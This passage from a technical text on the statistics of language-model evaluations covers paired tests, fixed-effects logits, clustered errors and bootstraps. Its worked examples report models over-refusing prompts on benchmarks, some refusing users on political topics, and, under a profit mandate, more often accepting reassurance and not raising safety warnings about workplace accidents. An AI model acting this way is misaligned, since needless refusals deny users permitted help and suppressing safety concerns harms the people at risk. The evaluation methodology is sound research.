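The paired calculation starts with a difference for each prompt, d_i, which is the prompt's refusal rate under A minus its rate under B. With one response per condition, d_i is +1 for 15 prompts, −1 for 5 and 0 for the other 180. Their mean, d̄, is again 5 points. Miller recommends calculating the standard error from these differences whenever two language models answer the same questions:

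SE = √{ Σ (d_i − d̄)² / [ n(n − 1) ] }

The standard error here is 2.2 points, which gives a confidence interval from 0.7 to 9.3 points. Without pairing, the evaluator would need about 770 prompts under each condition to reach the same precision.

The gain comes from the covariance between the two outcomes. The variance of a difference is

Var(r1 − r0) = Var(r1) + Var(r0) − 2 Cov(r1, r0)

and the unpaired formula leaves out the last term. If the two outcomes were unrelated, the model would refuse about 56% of the prompts under both conditions (0.775 × 0.725). It actually refused 70% under both, because some requests draw refusals under either system prompt and others under neither. The correlation between the outcomes is 0.74, and pairing reduces the variance by about the same proportion. If every prompt had the same probability of refusal, pairing would gain nothing.

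Miller expects scores to correlate even across unrelated language models, which makes the extra precision from pairing "free". In his worked example, where two models have equally variable scores and a correlation of 0.5, he mistakenly reports that pairing cuts the variance by a third. His formula gives a half.

The slip carries over to his advice on sample size. With K responses per question from each model, the number of questions needed to detect a difference of δ is

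n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K) / δ²

where ω² is the variance of the true differences across questions, and σ_A² and σ_B² are the average noise in a single response. The first factor is 7.85 for a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Without response noise, Miller calculates that an evaluator needs 969 questions to detect 3 points. The corrected ω² of 1/12 reduces this to about 730. With noisy responses and 198 questions, raising K from 1 to 10 lowers the smallest detectable difference from 12.9 points to 6.8 (Miller gives 13.2 and 7.5).

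An evaluator might also try to remove the noise by setting the temperature to zero. Miller advises against this, partly because it changes the behaviour under study. It can also increase the variance between questions. For example, if the true success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, a temperature of zero turns every rate into 0 or 1 and triples that variance.

If the effect varies between prompts, the paired formula slightly overestimates the uncertainty for an evaluator interested only in these 200, because it includes the variation that would come from choosing different prompts.

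### McNemar's test

McNemar's test checks whether the two conditions differ at all, using only the 20 prompts with different outcomes under A and B. If the system prompt has no effect on any prompt, each of these 20 is as likely to be a refusal under A as under B, like the toss of a fair coin. The chance of 15 or more heads in 20 tosses is 2.07%. Doubling this to allow for an equally large imbalance in the other direction gives an exact p-value of 0.04. An unpaired test of the same rates gives 0.25.

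The p-value from McNemar's test doesn't depend on the number of prompts with matching outcomes, but the risk difference does. With 1,980 matching prompts instead of 180, the p-value would still be 0.04, but the risk difference would be only 0.5 points. An evaluator should therefore report the difference and its interval along with the test. McNemar's test requires one response per prompt in each condition. With repeated samples, the evaluator can use the paired differences instead.

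### An intercept for each prompt

A linear probability model can produce the paired estimate if it gives every prompt its own intercept:

P(y = 1) = a_i + bT

These prompt fixed effects, a_i, absorb everything about a prompt that stays the same under both conditions, such as its topic or level of risk.

Least squares gives the same b if the analyst first subtracts each prompt's own mean from y and from T. With K responses under each condition, the mean of T is 1/2 for every prompt, so the centred T is +1/2 under the treatment and −1/2 under the control. The slope is the sum of centred T times y, divided by the sum of centred T squared. Each prompt adds K·d_i/2 to the numerator and 2K × 1/4 = K/2 to the denominator, so for N prompts

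b = Σ (K·d_i/2) / (N·K/2) = (1/N) Σ d_i

This is the mean within-prompt difference, which equals the difference between the two overall rates. In the example, least squares gives 5 points with or without the 200 intercepts. The intercepts change only the standard error. With one response per condition, the textbook standard error from this regression equals the paired one, 2.2 points. With more responses, the analyst has to cluster the standard errors by prompt to get the paired result.

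The equality depends on having the same number of responses to every prompt under each condition. If some runs fail, the prompts no longer count equally, and a prompt with responses under only one condition contributes nothing to b.

### Three odds ratios from one table

The marginal odds ratio compares the overall rates. It is (155/45) / (145/55), or 1.3.

A logit with an intercept for each prompt assumes that the treatment multiplies every prompt's odds by the same factor, e^b. Conditional logit estimates b without estimating the intercepts. Write p1 for a prompt's refusal probability under A and p0 for its probability under B. The chance of a refusal only under A is p1(1 − p0), and the chance of a refusal only under B is (1 − p1)p0. Their ratio is

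p1(1 − p0) / [ (1 − p1)p0 ] = [ p1/(1 − p1) ] / [ p0/(1 − p0) ] = e^b

The prompt's intercept cancels, so the ratio is the same for easy and hard prompts. The estimate is 15/5 = 3, with a 95% interval from about 1.1 to 8.3. The gap between the marginal 1.3 and the conditional 3 is an example of non-collapsibility.

An analyst who instead adds 200 indicator variables to ordinary logit software gets an odds ratio of 9. For the 180 prompts with matching outcomes, the likelihood keeps rising as the intercept goes to plus or minus infinity, so these prompts provide no information about b. Each of the other 20 has one refusal in two responses. Maximum likelihood makes its two fitted probabilities add up to 1, which requires an intercept of −b/2 and fitted log-odds of +b/2 under A and −b/2 under B. The fitted refusals under A must also add up to the observed 15:

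20 × F(b/2) = 15

A probability of 15/20 means log-odds of log 3, so b/2 = log 3 and b = 2 log 3. The estimated odds ratio is therefore 3² = 9.

### The incidental parameters problem

The 9 is a biased estimate of the same quantity that conditional logit estimates as 3, whereas the marginal 1.3 estimates a different quantity. Adding prompts would not remove the bias, because each new prompt adds an intercept that must be estimated from only two responses. With two responses per prompt, the estimated coefficient approaches twice the true one as the number of prompts grows. This is the incidental parameters problem, which Beck (2018), in *Estimating grouped data models with a binary dependent variable and fixed effects*, traces to a 1948 paper by Neyman and Scott.

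More samples per prompt shrink the bias because they improve the estimate of each prompt's intercept. With few responses, the intercept fits the prompt's outcomes too closely, and the fitted probabilities lie too near 0 or 1. The logistic curve is flatter there, so it takes a larger coefficient to produce the same difference in rates. For small effects, the estimated coefficient is too large by a factor of about N/(N − 1), where N is the number of responses per prompt across both conditions. If the true odds ratio is 3, the estimate on a benchmark with many prompts would be about 3.4 with five samples per prompt under each condition, and about 3.2 with ten.

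Beck, who writes about political data, considers the problem illusory in most of his field. The number of countries or municipalities is fixed, and the analyst can imagine collecting more observations on each, so the estimates converge. An AI evaluator can likewise expect the bias to disappear when drawing more samples for each prompt in a fixed benchmark, but not when adding more prompts and running each one only twice.

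A logit with hundreds of intercepts is inaccurate even when the bias is small. In Beck's simulations with 100 groups, its root mean squared error was 3.04 times that of conditional logit when each group had three observations, and 1.40 times when each had 20. The number of coefficients is part of the cause. When Beck added 100 irrelevant covariates to ungrouped data with 300 observations, the typical error of the logit coefficient rose by a factor of 9.15, compared with 1.29 in the corresponding linear regression.

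### Prompts whose outcome never varies

Conditional logit is therefore the better way to estimate the within-prompt odds ratio, but it cannot give the average treatment effect by itself. An odds ratio of 3 raises a refusal probability of 1% by 2 points and a probability of 37% by 27 points, the largest possible rise. The average effect depends on how many prompts have each starting probability, and conditional logit removes the intercepts that contain this information. It would estimate the same odds ratio of 3 from a benchmark with 1,980 matching prompts, where the risk difference is 0.5 points.

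The linear model keeps the prompts whose outcome never varies. *Estimating Grouped Data Models with a Binary-Dependent Variable and Fixed Effects* (Beck, 2019) shows that the linear model's coefficient is a weighted average of zero for the groups with all zeros or all ones and the coefficient for the remaining groups. In the example, the difference is 50 points among the 20 varying prompts and zero among the other 180, so the average across all 200 is 5 points.

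Beck uses data on whether national leaders have a graduate degree to show the effect of dropping groups. Across 1,146 country-year observations, the linear model associates democracy with a rise of 26.0 percentage points in the probability that a leader has one. Without the countries that never had such a leader, the estimate is 29.4 points, close to the logit's average effect of 29.8. The linear and logit results differed mainly because the logit had dropped 190 observations. In one study of military disputes that Beck cites in the longer paper, 93% of the data dropped out.

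Beck advises researchers to compare the linear and logit models on the same groups, and to report the linear estimate both with and without the groups whose outcomes don't vary. He writes that no data can settle which estimate is correct. In a group with all zeros, the covariate may have no effect, or some unmeasured factor may keep the probability so low that no observed change in the covariate could raise it enough to matter.

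In *Estimating group fixed effects in panel data with a binary dependent variable*, Timoneda (2020) objects more strongly to dropping groups, which he likens to choosing cases by their outcome. For example, a study of how repression affects transitions to democracy should not exclude China just because it has had no transition.

For a balanced benchmark, Timoneda's objection is decisive because the average treatment effect includes the prompts the model always refuses. With few samples, the restricted estimate is also misleading about the prompts it keeps. Suppose the odds ratio is 3 and each prompt gets one response per condition. No prompt can have an effect larger than 27 percentage points, but the average difference among the varying prompts is 50 points. This happens because those prompts were the ones whose outcomes differed by chance, and each has an observed difference of plus or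 minus 100 points.

Beck's letter assumes groups of roughly 20 observations or more, where this selection matters less. Claude Sonnet 4.6's results in *RefusalBench* are an intermediate case, with ten responses per prompt across the two conditions. A logit with prompt intercepts would drop at least the 24 prompts that the model refused every time. The linear estimates over all 36 prompts and over the 12 benign ones are both useful, because the benchmark labelled those 12 as benign before anyone saw the responses.

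In the longer paper, Beck also proposes a way to get an average effect from conditional logit. The analyst estimates b by conditional logit, holds it fixed while fitting the intercepts, and averages the resulting effects. In simulations with 100 groups of three observations, the linear model's error was 2.10 times as large as this method's. With 20 observations per group, the linear model was slightly better when outcomes were evenly split, but its error was 1.24 times as large when outcomes of 1 were uncommon.

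These results are weak evidence about paired evaluations. Beck's covariate was continuous and correlated with the intercepts, and he judged both methods only on groups whose outcomes varied. In the example with 200 prompts, his method assigns an effect of 27 points to each of the 20 varying prompts. Counting the other 180 as zero gives an average of 2.7 points, about half of the observed difference.

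Timoneda recommends the linear model with fixed effects when fewer than 25% or more than 75% of the outcomes are ones. Between those limits, he prefers a logit if the groups average more than 30 observations. This nearly reverses von Hippel's rule, which favours the linear model for moderate probabilities and the logit for extreme ones. Timoneda favours the linear model for rare outcomes because many groups never have them, and a logit with fixed effects drops those groups. However, he judges the models largely by their predicted probabilities. An evaluator who wants only the average effect over a balanced benchmark doesn't need either rule.

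### Bounds on the average effect

A logit with fixed effects may still be enough to narrow the average effect to a small range. *Identification and Estimation of Average Marginal Effects in Fixed Effects Logit Models* (Davezies, D'Haultfœuille and Laage, 2021) derives the tightest possible bounds without assuming anything about how the intercepts vary between units or relate to the covariates.

With N responses per unit, the data determine the first N moments (the mean, the mean of the squares, and so on) of a distribution related to the units' underlying probabilities. The average effect also depends on moment N + 1. The known moments restrict that moment to an interval no wider than 1/4^N, so each extra response narrows the possible range by about a factor of four. In one design with a continuous covariate, the true average effect is 20.67 points per unit of the covariate. The bounds are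 20.06 and 21.24 with two responses per unit, and 20.59 and 20.69 with three.

Sampling error matters much more than the width of these bounds. With 1,000 units and two observations of each, a 95% confidence interval in this design is about 21 points wide on average. Davezies and colleagues also offer a simpler method that replaces the unknown moment with an approximation based on the known ones and widens the confidence interval to allow for the largest possible error.

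They compared this simpler method with a linear fixed-effects model in simulations with 1,000 units. When the logit coefficient was 1, both methods had little bias and their 95% intervals contained the true effect about 95% of the time. When the coefficient was 2, the true effect was 50 points and the linear estimate was between 5 and 6 points too low:

| Observations per unit | Coverage, simpler logit method | Coverage, linear model |
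|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99% | 78% |
| 3 | 96% | 67% |
| 4 | 95% | 50% |

The linear model's coverage falls as the number of observations grows because its interval narrows around the wrong value. When the errors were normally distributed, which violates the logit method's assumptions, that method's coverage was still at least 95% for the larger coefficient, while the linear model's was between 63% and 85%.

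This failure does not carry over to a balanced comparison of two conditions, where the linear model has no curve to approximate. The simulated covariate was continuous, and each unit's intercept depended on the covariate's value in the last period. When Davezies and colleagues set all the intercepts to zero, the linear model's coverage with four observations fell only to 89%. A balanced comparison also makes the bounds unnecessary. In their formulas for binary treatments, the unknown moment drops out when every unit has responses under both conditions, because both average probabilities can then be estimated directly from the data.

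Logs of real use are a more serious problem for the linear model. Suppose an analyst compares two language models and gives each user a separate intercept. Only users who tried both models affect the linear coefficient. Davezies and colleagues call such units "movers" and the rest "stayers", and warn that the two groups may respond differently. If a quarter of the users tried both models and the choice of model makes no difference to the other users' outcomes, the linear coefficient is four times the average effect over all users. The logit bounds include the stayers, but they rely on the assumption that switching models multiplies every user's odds by the same factor.

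## Dependent responses and small numbers of clusters

Pairing cancels the differences between prompts only when both conditions use the same prompts. Often the conditions use different prompts, or the responses share something else, such as a template or a user who wrote many of the requests. A cluster is a group of responses that may resemble each other. Ignoring clusters usually makes an estimate look more precise than it is, whichever regression the evaluator uses.

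### The design effect

Suppose an evaluator tests two system prompts on separate sets of 100 requests and samples 10 responses to each request, so each condition has 1,000 responses. The intraclass correlation, r, is the correlation between two responses to the same request. It is 0 if every request has the same probability of refusal, and 1 if each request draws either a refusal every time or an answer every time. With m responses per request, the variance of the refusal rate exceeds the variance for independent responses by a factor called the design effect:

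design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus the covariances between all ordered pairs. Each response has a variance of p(1 − p) and a covariance of r·p(1 − p) with each of the m − 1 other responses to its request, so the variance of the sum is 1 + (m − 1)r times what it would be if the responses were independent.

If r is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 1,000 responses carry as much information as 182 independent ones. For a refusal rate of 30%, the standard error is 3.4 percentage points, compared with 1.4 if the responses were independent. Even an unlimited number of samples from the same requests would carry only as much information as 200 independent responses, while sampling 1,000 requests once each would give 1,000 independent responses. These results agree with Miller's variance formula, in which r is the share of the total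 variance that lies between requests.

Miller reports that clustered standard errors on some popular evaluations are more than three times as large as the naive ones. The variance is then more than nine times as large, so these evaluations contain less than a ninth of the information that the same number of independent questions would provide.

### Cluster-robust standard errors

An analyst doesn't need to know r to correct for it. Let x_i be the list of predictors for response i, with a 1 for the intercept, and let e_i be its residual. For each cluster g, the analyst adds up the products of the two:

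s_g = Σ_(i in g) x_i e_i

The cluster-robust variance of the linear model's coefficients is then

V = A⁻¹ ( Σ_g s_g s_g′ ) A⁻¹, with A = Σ_i x_i x_i′

The ordinary robust formula squares each residual and then adds the squares. The clustered formula first adds the residuals within each cluster and then squares each total. Residuals in the same cluster therefore increase the estimated variance when they share a sign and reduce it when they offset each other.

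The logit uses the same formula with two substitutions. The residual is y_i − p_i, where p_i is the fitted probability, and each term of A carries a weight of p_i(1 − p_i). With the treatment as the only predictor, the two models even give the same standard error in percentage points. Write S_g1 for cluster g's sum of residuals under the treatment and S_g0 for its sum under the control. The linear model gives

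Var(b) = Σ_g ( S_g1/n1 − S_g0/n0 )²

In the logit model, cluster g shifts the treated log-odds by S_g1 / [n1·r1(1 − r1)]. Converting log-odds to a probability multiplies this shift by r1(1 − r1), which gives S_g1/n1, the same as in the linear model. The need for clustering is therefore not a reason to prefer either model.

If a cluster contains both conditions, the two terms in the bracket partly cancel. This is why clustering by prompt reproduces the paired standard error. The formula allows any pattern of dependence within clusters, but it assumes many independent clusters.

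### Repeated users in chat logs

Clustering the standard errors can overturn a result. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, estimated how a refusal affects whether a user sends another message, using public logs of conversations with 15 language models. The method compares conversations that began with similar prompts, some of which the language model happened to refuse. It combines a statistical model of which users are refused with one of which users continue. Its standard errors need the same correction as those of a linear regression or logit, although it is neither.

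One data set contains 29,936 conversations between GPT-3.5-turbo and 10,130 users. A refusal appeared to raise the chance of another message by 8.2 percentage points:

| Assumption about dependence | 95% confidence interval, in points |
|---|---|
| Conversations independent | 6.0 to 10.3 |
| Clusters of near-duplicate prompts | 0.3 to 16.0 |
| Clusters of conversations by the same user | −5.9 to 22.2 |

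Clustering by user multiplied the standard error by 6.55, which means a design effect of 43. The users averaged only three conversations each. If every user had exactly three, the design effect for a simple rate could not exceed 3, even with perfect correlation. Most of the variance must therefore come from a few heavy users or from a few conversations with large weights in the estimate. For a simple rate with clusters of unequal size, the m in the design effect becomes Σm²/Σm, which large clusters dominate.

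The dependence also helps explain the surprising sign. Kireyev found that, in this data set, 78% of the non-empty messages after a refusal retried or escalated the refused request. Comparing only conversations by different users reduced the estimate to 1.9 points, with an interval from −3.5 to 7.3.

Users and near-duplicate prompts are overlapping groupings, since one user can send many prompts and many users can send the same one. To allow for both, an analyst can add the variance clustered by user to the variance clustered by prompt, then subtract the variance clustered by combination of user and prompt. Four of the 13 main data sets in *RAW* have no user identifiers, so Kireyev could cluster them only by prompt. This barely changed the intervals for those data sets, but the intervals may still be too narrow, because prompt clusters miss most of the dependence between a user's different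 requests.

### Choosing the clusters

The right cluster depends on how the evaluator assigned the conditions and on what the result should apply to. If an evaluator writes 20 templates and fills each with 50 names, outcomes for prompts from the same template are likely to be correlated, which clustering by prompt would ignore. Clustering by template allows for this correlation and for correlation among repeated samples of the same prompt. In general, when one grouping nests inside another, clustering on the larger one allows for dependence within both, but it leaves fewer clusters from which to estimate the variance.

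MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2023) present formal tests for this choice in *Testing for the appropriate level of clustering in linear regression models*. The tests can detect dependence in the data, but an evaluator can't use them to determine whether the prompts are the whole subject of interest or a sample from a larger set.

This is Keller and colleagues' distinction between benchmark and generalised accuracy. In the example with 100 requests and a refusal rate of 30%, the standard error is 1.0 point for those requests alone and 3.4 points if they are a sample. The naive figure of 1.4 points is too large for the first target and too small for the second. Two language models may therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy, as NIST's *New Report* points out.

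The same question arises for language models. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six AI systems and classified each system separately on each topic. When users asked about abortion, Claude answered strongly conservative users 35% of the time and almost never answered anyone else, while Google's Gemma refused everyone. The systems are fixed here because the findings concern those six, so the analysis doesn't need a standard error for a population of AI systems.

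The *RefusalBench* comparison of Anthropic's models with the others is harder to classify. Weidener and colleagues' logit gives an odds ratio of 21.03, with a 95% interval of 14.58 to 30.34 when standard errors are clustered by prompt and 5.70 to 77.55 when they are clustered by language model. On the log-odds scale, the standard error clustered by model is about 3.6 times the one clustered by prompt. Every prompt went to both groups of models, so differences between prompts largely cancel, but each model belongs to only one group, so differences between models don't.

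The wider interval, which Weidener and colleagues call the honest answer, is better for judging whether Anthropic's models in general refuse more than other companies' models. To judge only whether these four Anthropic models refused more than these 14 others on prompts of this kind, it is reasonable to treat the models as fixed and cluster by prompt. The 141 prompts also fall into 47 families that each share a task, so clustering by family would be safer than clustering by prompt.

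Even the wider interval is probably too narrow for the general question. It is calculated as if the four Anthropic models were independent, but Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 gave different outcomes in only 6 of 703 matched trials. Clustering by company would not solve this, because all the Anthropic responses would fall into one cluster, and the logit's estimating equations make the residuals in that cluster add up to zero. The estimated uncertainty about Anthropic's refusal rate would then be almost zero.

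### The random-intercept logit

Cluster-robust errors leave the regression as it is and correct its uncertainty. A random-intercept logit builds the clusters into the model:

log[ p / (1 − p) ] = a + u_g + bT

The simplest generalised linear mixed model gives each cluster its own shift in log-odds, u_g, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Because u_g is unobserved, the likelihood of a cluster's responses is an average over all possible values of u_g. The analyst estimates the single number σ instead of hundreds of separate intercepts, which avoids the incidental parameters problem.

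The coefficient b is conditional, because it compares the two conditions within the same cluster. To get the average effect over a population of clusters, the analyst has to integrate over the intercepts:

D = ∫ [ F(a + b + u) − F(a + u) ] φ(u) du

where F converts log-odds to a probability and φ is the density of u. Take a = −2, b = 1 and σ = 2, with prompts as the clusters. For a prompt with u = 0, the refusal rate rises from 11.9% to 26.9%, or 15.0 points. Over all prompts, the average rate rises from 22.5% to 35.2%, or 12.7 points. The conditional odds ratio is 2.7 and the marginal one is 1.9. Setting u to zero and reporting 15.0 points as the average effect would be a mistake.

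An evaluator interested only in the benchmark's own prompts can instead average over those prompts, using each one's expected probability under each condition given its observed responses. If every prompt has the same number of responses under both conditions, the maximum-likelihood equations make the result equal the raw difference in rates, so the random intercepts do not change the estimated average effect. They matter when the evaluator wants to extrapolate to new prompts, and the estimate then depends on how well a normal distribution describes the intercepts.

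The model also assumes that the treatment shifts every cluster's log-odds by the same amount, b. A random slope relaxes this by replacing b with b + v_g, where v_g varies between clusters. If the v_g have a standard deviation of τ, sampling G clusters adds τ²/G to the variance of the estimate of b. A model with only a random intercept leaves this term out, even when the effects differ greatly between clusters.

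### Two scales for one correlation

Random-intercept models also yield an intraclass correlation, but on a different scale from the one in the design effect. The usual formula imagines that a response is a refusal when a hidden continuous score passes a threshold. In a logit model, the random part of that score has a variance of π²/3, or 3.29, so the correlation between two hidden scores from the same cluster is

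r = σ² / (σ² + 3.29)

Weidener and colleagues report a variance of 0.405 on the log-odds scale and an intraclass correlation of 0.022 for the prompts in *RefusalBench*. With that variance, the formula gives an intraclass correlation of 0.11, five times the reported value.

The two figures may still be compatible. Weidener and colleagues describe the 0.022 as a share of the variance in outcomes, which suggests that they calculated it from the ones and zeros. Most of the 18 language models in the regression refuse either very often or almost never, so changing the prompt seldom changes the outcome. A log-odds variance of 0.405 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.015 between different models' responses to the same prompt, according to a rough calculation from the models' published refusal rates. The paper's Bayesian mixed model estimates a prompt variance of 0.85, which would give a correlation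 of about 0.03. It also estimates a variance of 2.70 between language models, so refusals vary much more with the language model than with the prompt.

Clustered standard errors allow for any correlation within clusters, so the low correlation doesn't confirm that they are appropriate without a mixed model, as Weidener and colleagues argue it does. A correlation of 0.022 also isn't negligible here. Each prompt has 90 responses, five from each of 18 models, so the design effect for the panel's overall refusal rate is 1 + 89 × 0.022, or about 3.

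### Mixed models compared with simple averages

Keller and colleagues tested mixed models on results from 22 language models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions; BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks; and Global-MMLU Lite, a multilingual test of knowledge. They compared three ways to estimate accuracy on GPQA-Diamond. The first is a simple average, whose standard error is the standard deviation of the results divided by the square root of the number of questions. The second uses several trials per question and also needs no regression. The third is a generalised linear mixed model.

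All three methods gave similar estimates of accuracy but different confidence intervals. For benchmark accuracy, the simple average's intervals were much wider than necessary because they included variation from the choice of questions. For generalised accuracy, the simple average's intervals were valid but the widest, followed by the second method's and then the mixed model's.

NIST claims this advantage only for mixed models that are "well specified", and says that they need more assumptions than the other methods. An incorrect assumption about how difficulty varies between questions could make the intervals too narrow. Analysts have some ways to check the mixed model's assumptions, but a plain average with a suitable standard error doesn't need those assumptions. The comparison also concerns the accuracy of each language model. In a difference between two conditions on the same questions,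 much of the variation in difficulty cancels, so modelling it may help less.

Mixed models can also help an evaluator decide what to collect next. A set of language models averaged roughly 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with questions about tables of data and one about whether arguments are logically valid. According to NIST, the models answered each table question more consistently than each logic question, but their scores varied more between table questions. The table questions therefore have the higher intraclass correlation in the design effect. Writing new questions would help more on the table task, while repeated samples would help more on the logic task.

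### Eight language models and a profit mandate

The choice between these methods matters a lot when there are few clusters. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) reports an experiment in which eight language models from different companies reviewed documents with an ambiguous safety warning, such as a rising number of workplace accidents. In the control condition, the system prompt described the company and its policies. In the main treatment, it also told the model that its primary objective was to maximise profitability. A third condition used a longer version of this mandate. Each model read each of three documents 50 times per condition, for a total of 3,600 trials.

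A panel of three language models judged whether each response was permissive, meaning that it accepted an internal expert's reassurance and didn't raise the issue. One of the three judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was also among the eight models being tested. The main mandate raised the rate of permissive responses by 6.8 percentage points. So reports the effect under five specifications. The standard errors in the last column follow from the published intervals:

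| Specification | Odds ratio | 95% interval | p-value | Standard error, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain logit | 1.51 | 1.24 to 1.84 | < 0.001 | 0.10 |
| Fixed effects for document and model | 2.10 | 1.61 to 2.75 | < 0.001 | 0.14 |
| Plain logit, clustered by model | 1.51 | 1.04 to 2.19 | 0.031 | 0.19 |
| Fixed effects, clustered by model | 2.10 | 0.97 to 4.57 | 0.060 | 0.40 |
| Random intercept for each model | 1.72 | 1.47 to 2.01 | < 0.001 | 0.08 |

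The odds ratio rises from 1.51 (marginal) to 2.10 (conditional on the model and document) because of non-collapsibility, not confounding, since every model read every document equally often under each condition. The random-intercept logit conditions on the model but has no listed term for the document, which would explain why its odds ratio of 1.72 lies between the other two.

Clustering widens the confidence intervals but does not change the odds ratios. Since each model took part in both conditions, general differences in how permissive the models are largely cancel. The remaining differences are in how the models reacted to the mandate, which varied widely. The effect was 20.7 percentage points for OpenAI's o4-mini, more than 15 for xAI's Grok 3 Mini and about 12 for DeepSeek R1, but close to zero for Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3.

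With fixed effects, the clustered standard error doubles again, from 0.19 to 0.40. Most of this is a change of scale, because the coefficient also grows by a factor of 1.8, from 0.41 to 0.74. The ratio of the coefficient to its standard error falls only from 2.2 to 1.9, but that moves the p-value above 0.05.

So treats the random-intercept result as primary and attributes the p-value of 0.060 to differences between models, compounded by the small number of clusters. That explanation is right, but the random intercept only allows some models to be more permissive than others in both conditions. It still assumes that the mandate multiplies the odds by the same factor, estimated at 1.72, for o4-mini and Claude. Because the models reacted differently to the mandate, the analysis also needs a random slope for it. Without one, the interval from 1.47 to 2.01 leaves out the main source of uncertainty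 about how other language models would react.

The random-intercept standard error is also suspiciously small. Conditioning on the model should increase a logit coefficient's standard error, as the fixed effects did, but here it fell from 0.10 to 0.08. An approximate fitting method could be responsible, since some such methods understate uncertainty.

The evidence is strong for the eight models in the experiment. These models are fixed, so the only uncertainty comes from the randomness of their responses, and even the plain logit gives a p-value below 0.001. The evidence is much weaker for language models in general. The clustered p-values of 0.031 and 0.060 come from a normal distribution, which makes them too small with only eight clusters. A t distribution with seven degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of clusters, raises them to about 0.07 and 0.10.

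### One number per cluster

For a balanced experiment, a simple alternative is to calculate the effect in each cluster in percentage points and run an ordinary t-test on those effects, without fitting a logit. With the profit mandate, the three largest effects and the average of 6.8 points imply a standard error across models of at least 2.8 points. The 95% interval for the average effect in a wider population of models is therefore at least as wide as about 0.2 to 13.4 points, and the p-value is at least 0.045.

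A second experiment with four models allows the same test across industries. In it, So found that the mandate raised the permissive rate by 5.8 points in healthcare, 8.3 in hospitality, 10.0 in investment management, 15.8 in telecoms and 20.0 in advice on mergers. The average is 12.0 points, with a standard error of 2.6 and a 95% interval from 4.8 to 19.2. Only two of the five effects are significant on their own, but all five together give a p-value of 0.01. The effect is therefore unlikely to depend on the three documents in the main experiment, though this test provides no further evidence about other language models.

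The jackknife extends this idea to unbalanced data and to regressions with covariates. The analyst leaves out one cluster at a time and refits the regression, which gives G estimates, b_(1) to b_(G). The variance is

V = [ (G − 1)/G ] Σ_g ( b_(g) − b )²

In a balanced experiment with equal clusters, this reproduces the standard error from the t-test exactly. The standard error from the basic cluster-robust formula is √[(G − 1)/G] times as large, or about 6% smaller with eight clusters. The gap can be much larger if one cluster dominates the estimate, because that cluster pulls the fitted values towards its own outcomes and shrinks its own residuals. Clusters can be very unequal, as with *RAW*'s heavy users. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb, 2022) draws on several papers about clusters of very different sizes.

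### The wild cluster bootstrap

The ordinary bootstrap resamples whole clusters, which works badly when there are few, because some resamples may omit all the clusters with an unusual effect or contain little else. The wild cluster bootstrap keeps every cluster and changes the signs of its residuals. For a linear model, the test of no effect has four steps:

1. Fit the regression without the treatment, and keep the fitted values and residuals.
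2. For each cluster, toss a coin and multiply all its residuals by +1 or −1.
3. Add the new residuals to the fitted values to create new outcomes, refit the full regression and calculate the treatment's cluster-robust t-statistic.
4. Repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of these t-statistics that are at least as far from zero as the original one.

Tossing one coin per cluster preserves the dependence within clusters. The bootstrap distribution, which replaces the t or normal distribution, also reflects the clusters' actual sizes and residuals. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2023), in *Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap Methods for Cluster-Robust Inference*, describe eight versions of the bootstrap, some of which use the jackknife to correct residuals that are too small. They note that multiplying all the cluster scores (the s_g in the variance formula) by the same factor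 leaves the bootstrap t-statistics unchanged. This rescaling changes a bootstrap test based on the coefficient alone, which is one reason to use the t-statistic.

With few clusters, there are few sign patterns. Five clusters have 2⁵ = 32 patterns, and two of these patterns, the original and its mirror image, always give a t-statistic as extreme as the observed one. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 2/32, or about 0.06, even though the mandate had a positive effect in all five industries and the t-test gave 0.01. Drawing the multipliers from six possible values instead of two gives more patterns.

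In a balanced experiment, the procedure amounts to flipping the signs of the cluster effects. The eight models in the main experiment give 256 possible sign patterns. If all eight effects are positive, only two patterns are as extreme as the data, and the p-value is 0.008. If the three effects near zero are zero or slightly negative, changing their signs doesn't reduce the average, so at least 16 patterns are as extreme as the data and the p-value is at least 0.06. The conclusion at the 5% level could therefore depend on differences of a fraction of a point in models that hardly reacted to the mandate.

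The third step produces outcomes such as 0.4 or −0.2, which a linear regression can use but an ordinary logit can't. A logit version therefore flips the signs of the scores and approximates the resulting change in the coefficients, without creating new outcomes. This makes the linear model somewhat more convenient with few clusters, although the jackknife works for both because it only requires refitting. A Bayesian multilevel model can stabilise estimates of how much effects vary between clusters, but with eight clusters the prior will noticeably influence those estimates.

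### A permutation test for a single provider

When the treatment varies only between clusters, a permutation test shows how much the choice of unit matters. There are 3,060 ways to choose 4 of the 18 models in *RefusalBench*, and the test's p-value is the share of these choices with an average refusal rate at least as high as that of Anthropic's four. By Weidener and colleagues' published rates, 8 choices qualify, so the p-value is 0.003. Their logit with clusters of prompts gave a p-value of 1.3 × 10⁻⁵⁹.

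But a random choice of four models would usually mix companies, while Anthropic's models share training methods and a content filter. If we treat each company as one unit, Anthropic's average refusal rate of 78.9% is the second highest of 12, after Moonshot AI, whose only model refused 94.6% of the time. The p-value is then 2/12, or 0.17. Anthropic's four models clearly refused more than most of the others on these prompts, but one company provides very little evidence about whether its refusal rate is unusual among AI companies.

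## Confidence intervals in small samples

Uncertainty is hard to estimate from few responses, as it is from few clusters. Suppose a new safeguard stops 20 of 20 attacks and the old one stops 18 of 20 other attacks. Without covariates, the linear and logit models both reproduce these rates and so estimate a difference of 10 percentage points. In a randomised comparison, this estimate is unbiased however small the sample, but the confidence interval around it can be badly wrong.

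The usual interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, runs from −3 to 23 points. HC2 standard errors widen it only slightly, to −3.5 to 23.5. The logit coefficient is infinite, because a rate of 100% has infinite odds, but standardising the fitted probabilities gives −3 to 23 again. Newcombe's interval, which is designed for small samples, runs from −8 to 30, so the choice of interval matters more here than the choice of regression.

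### Why the usual interval is too narrow

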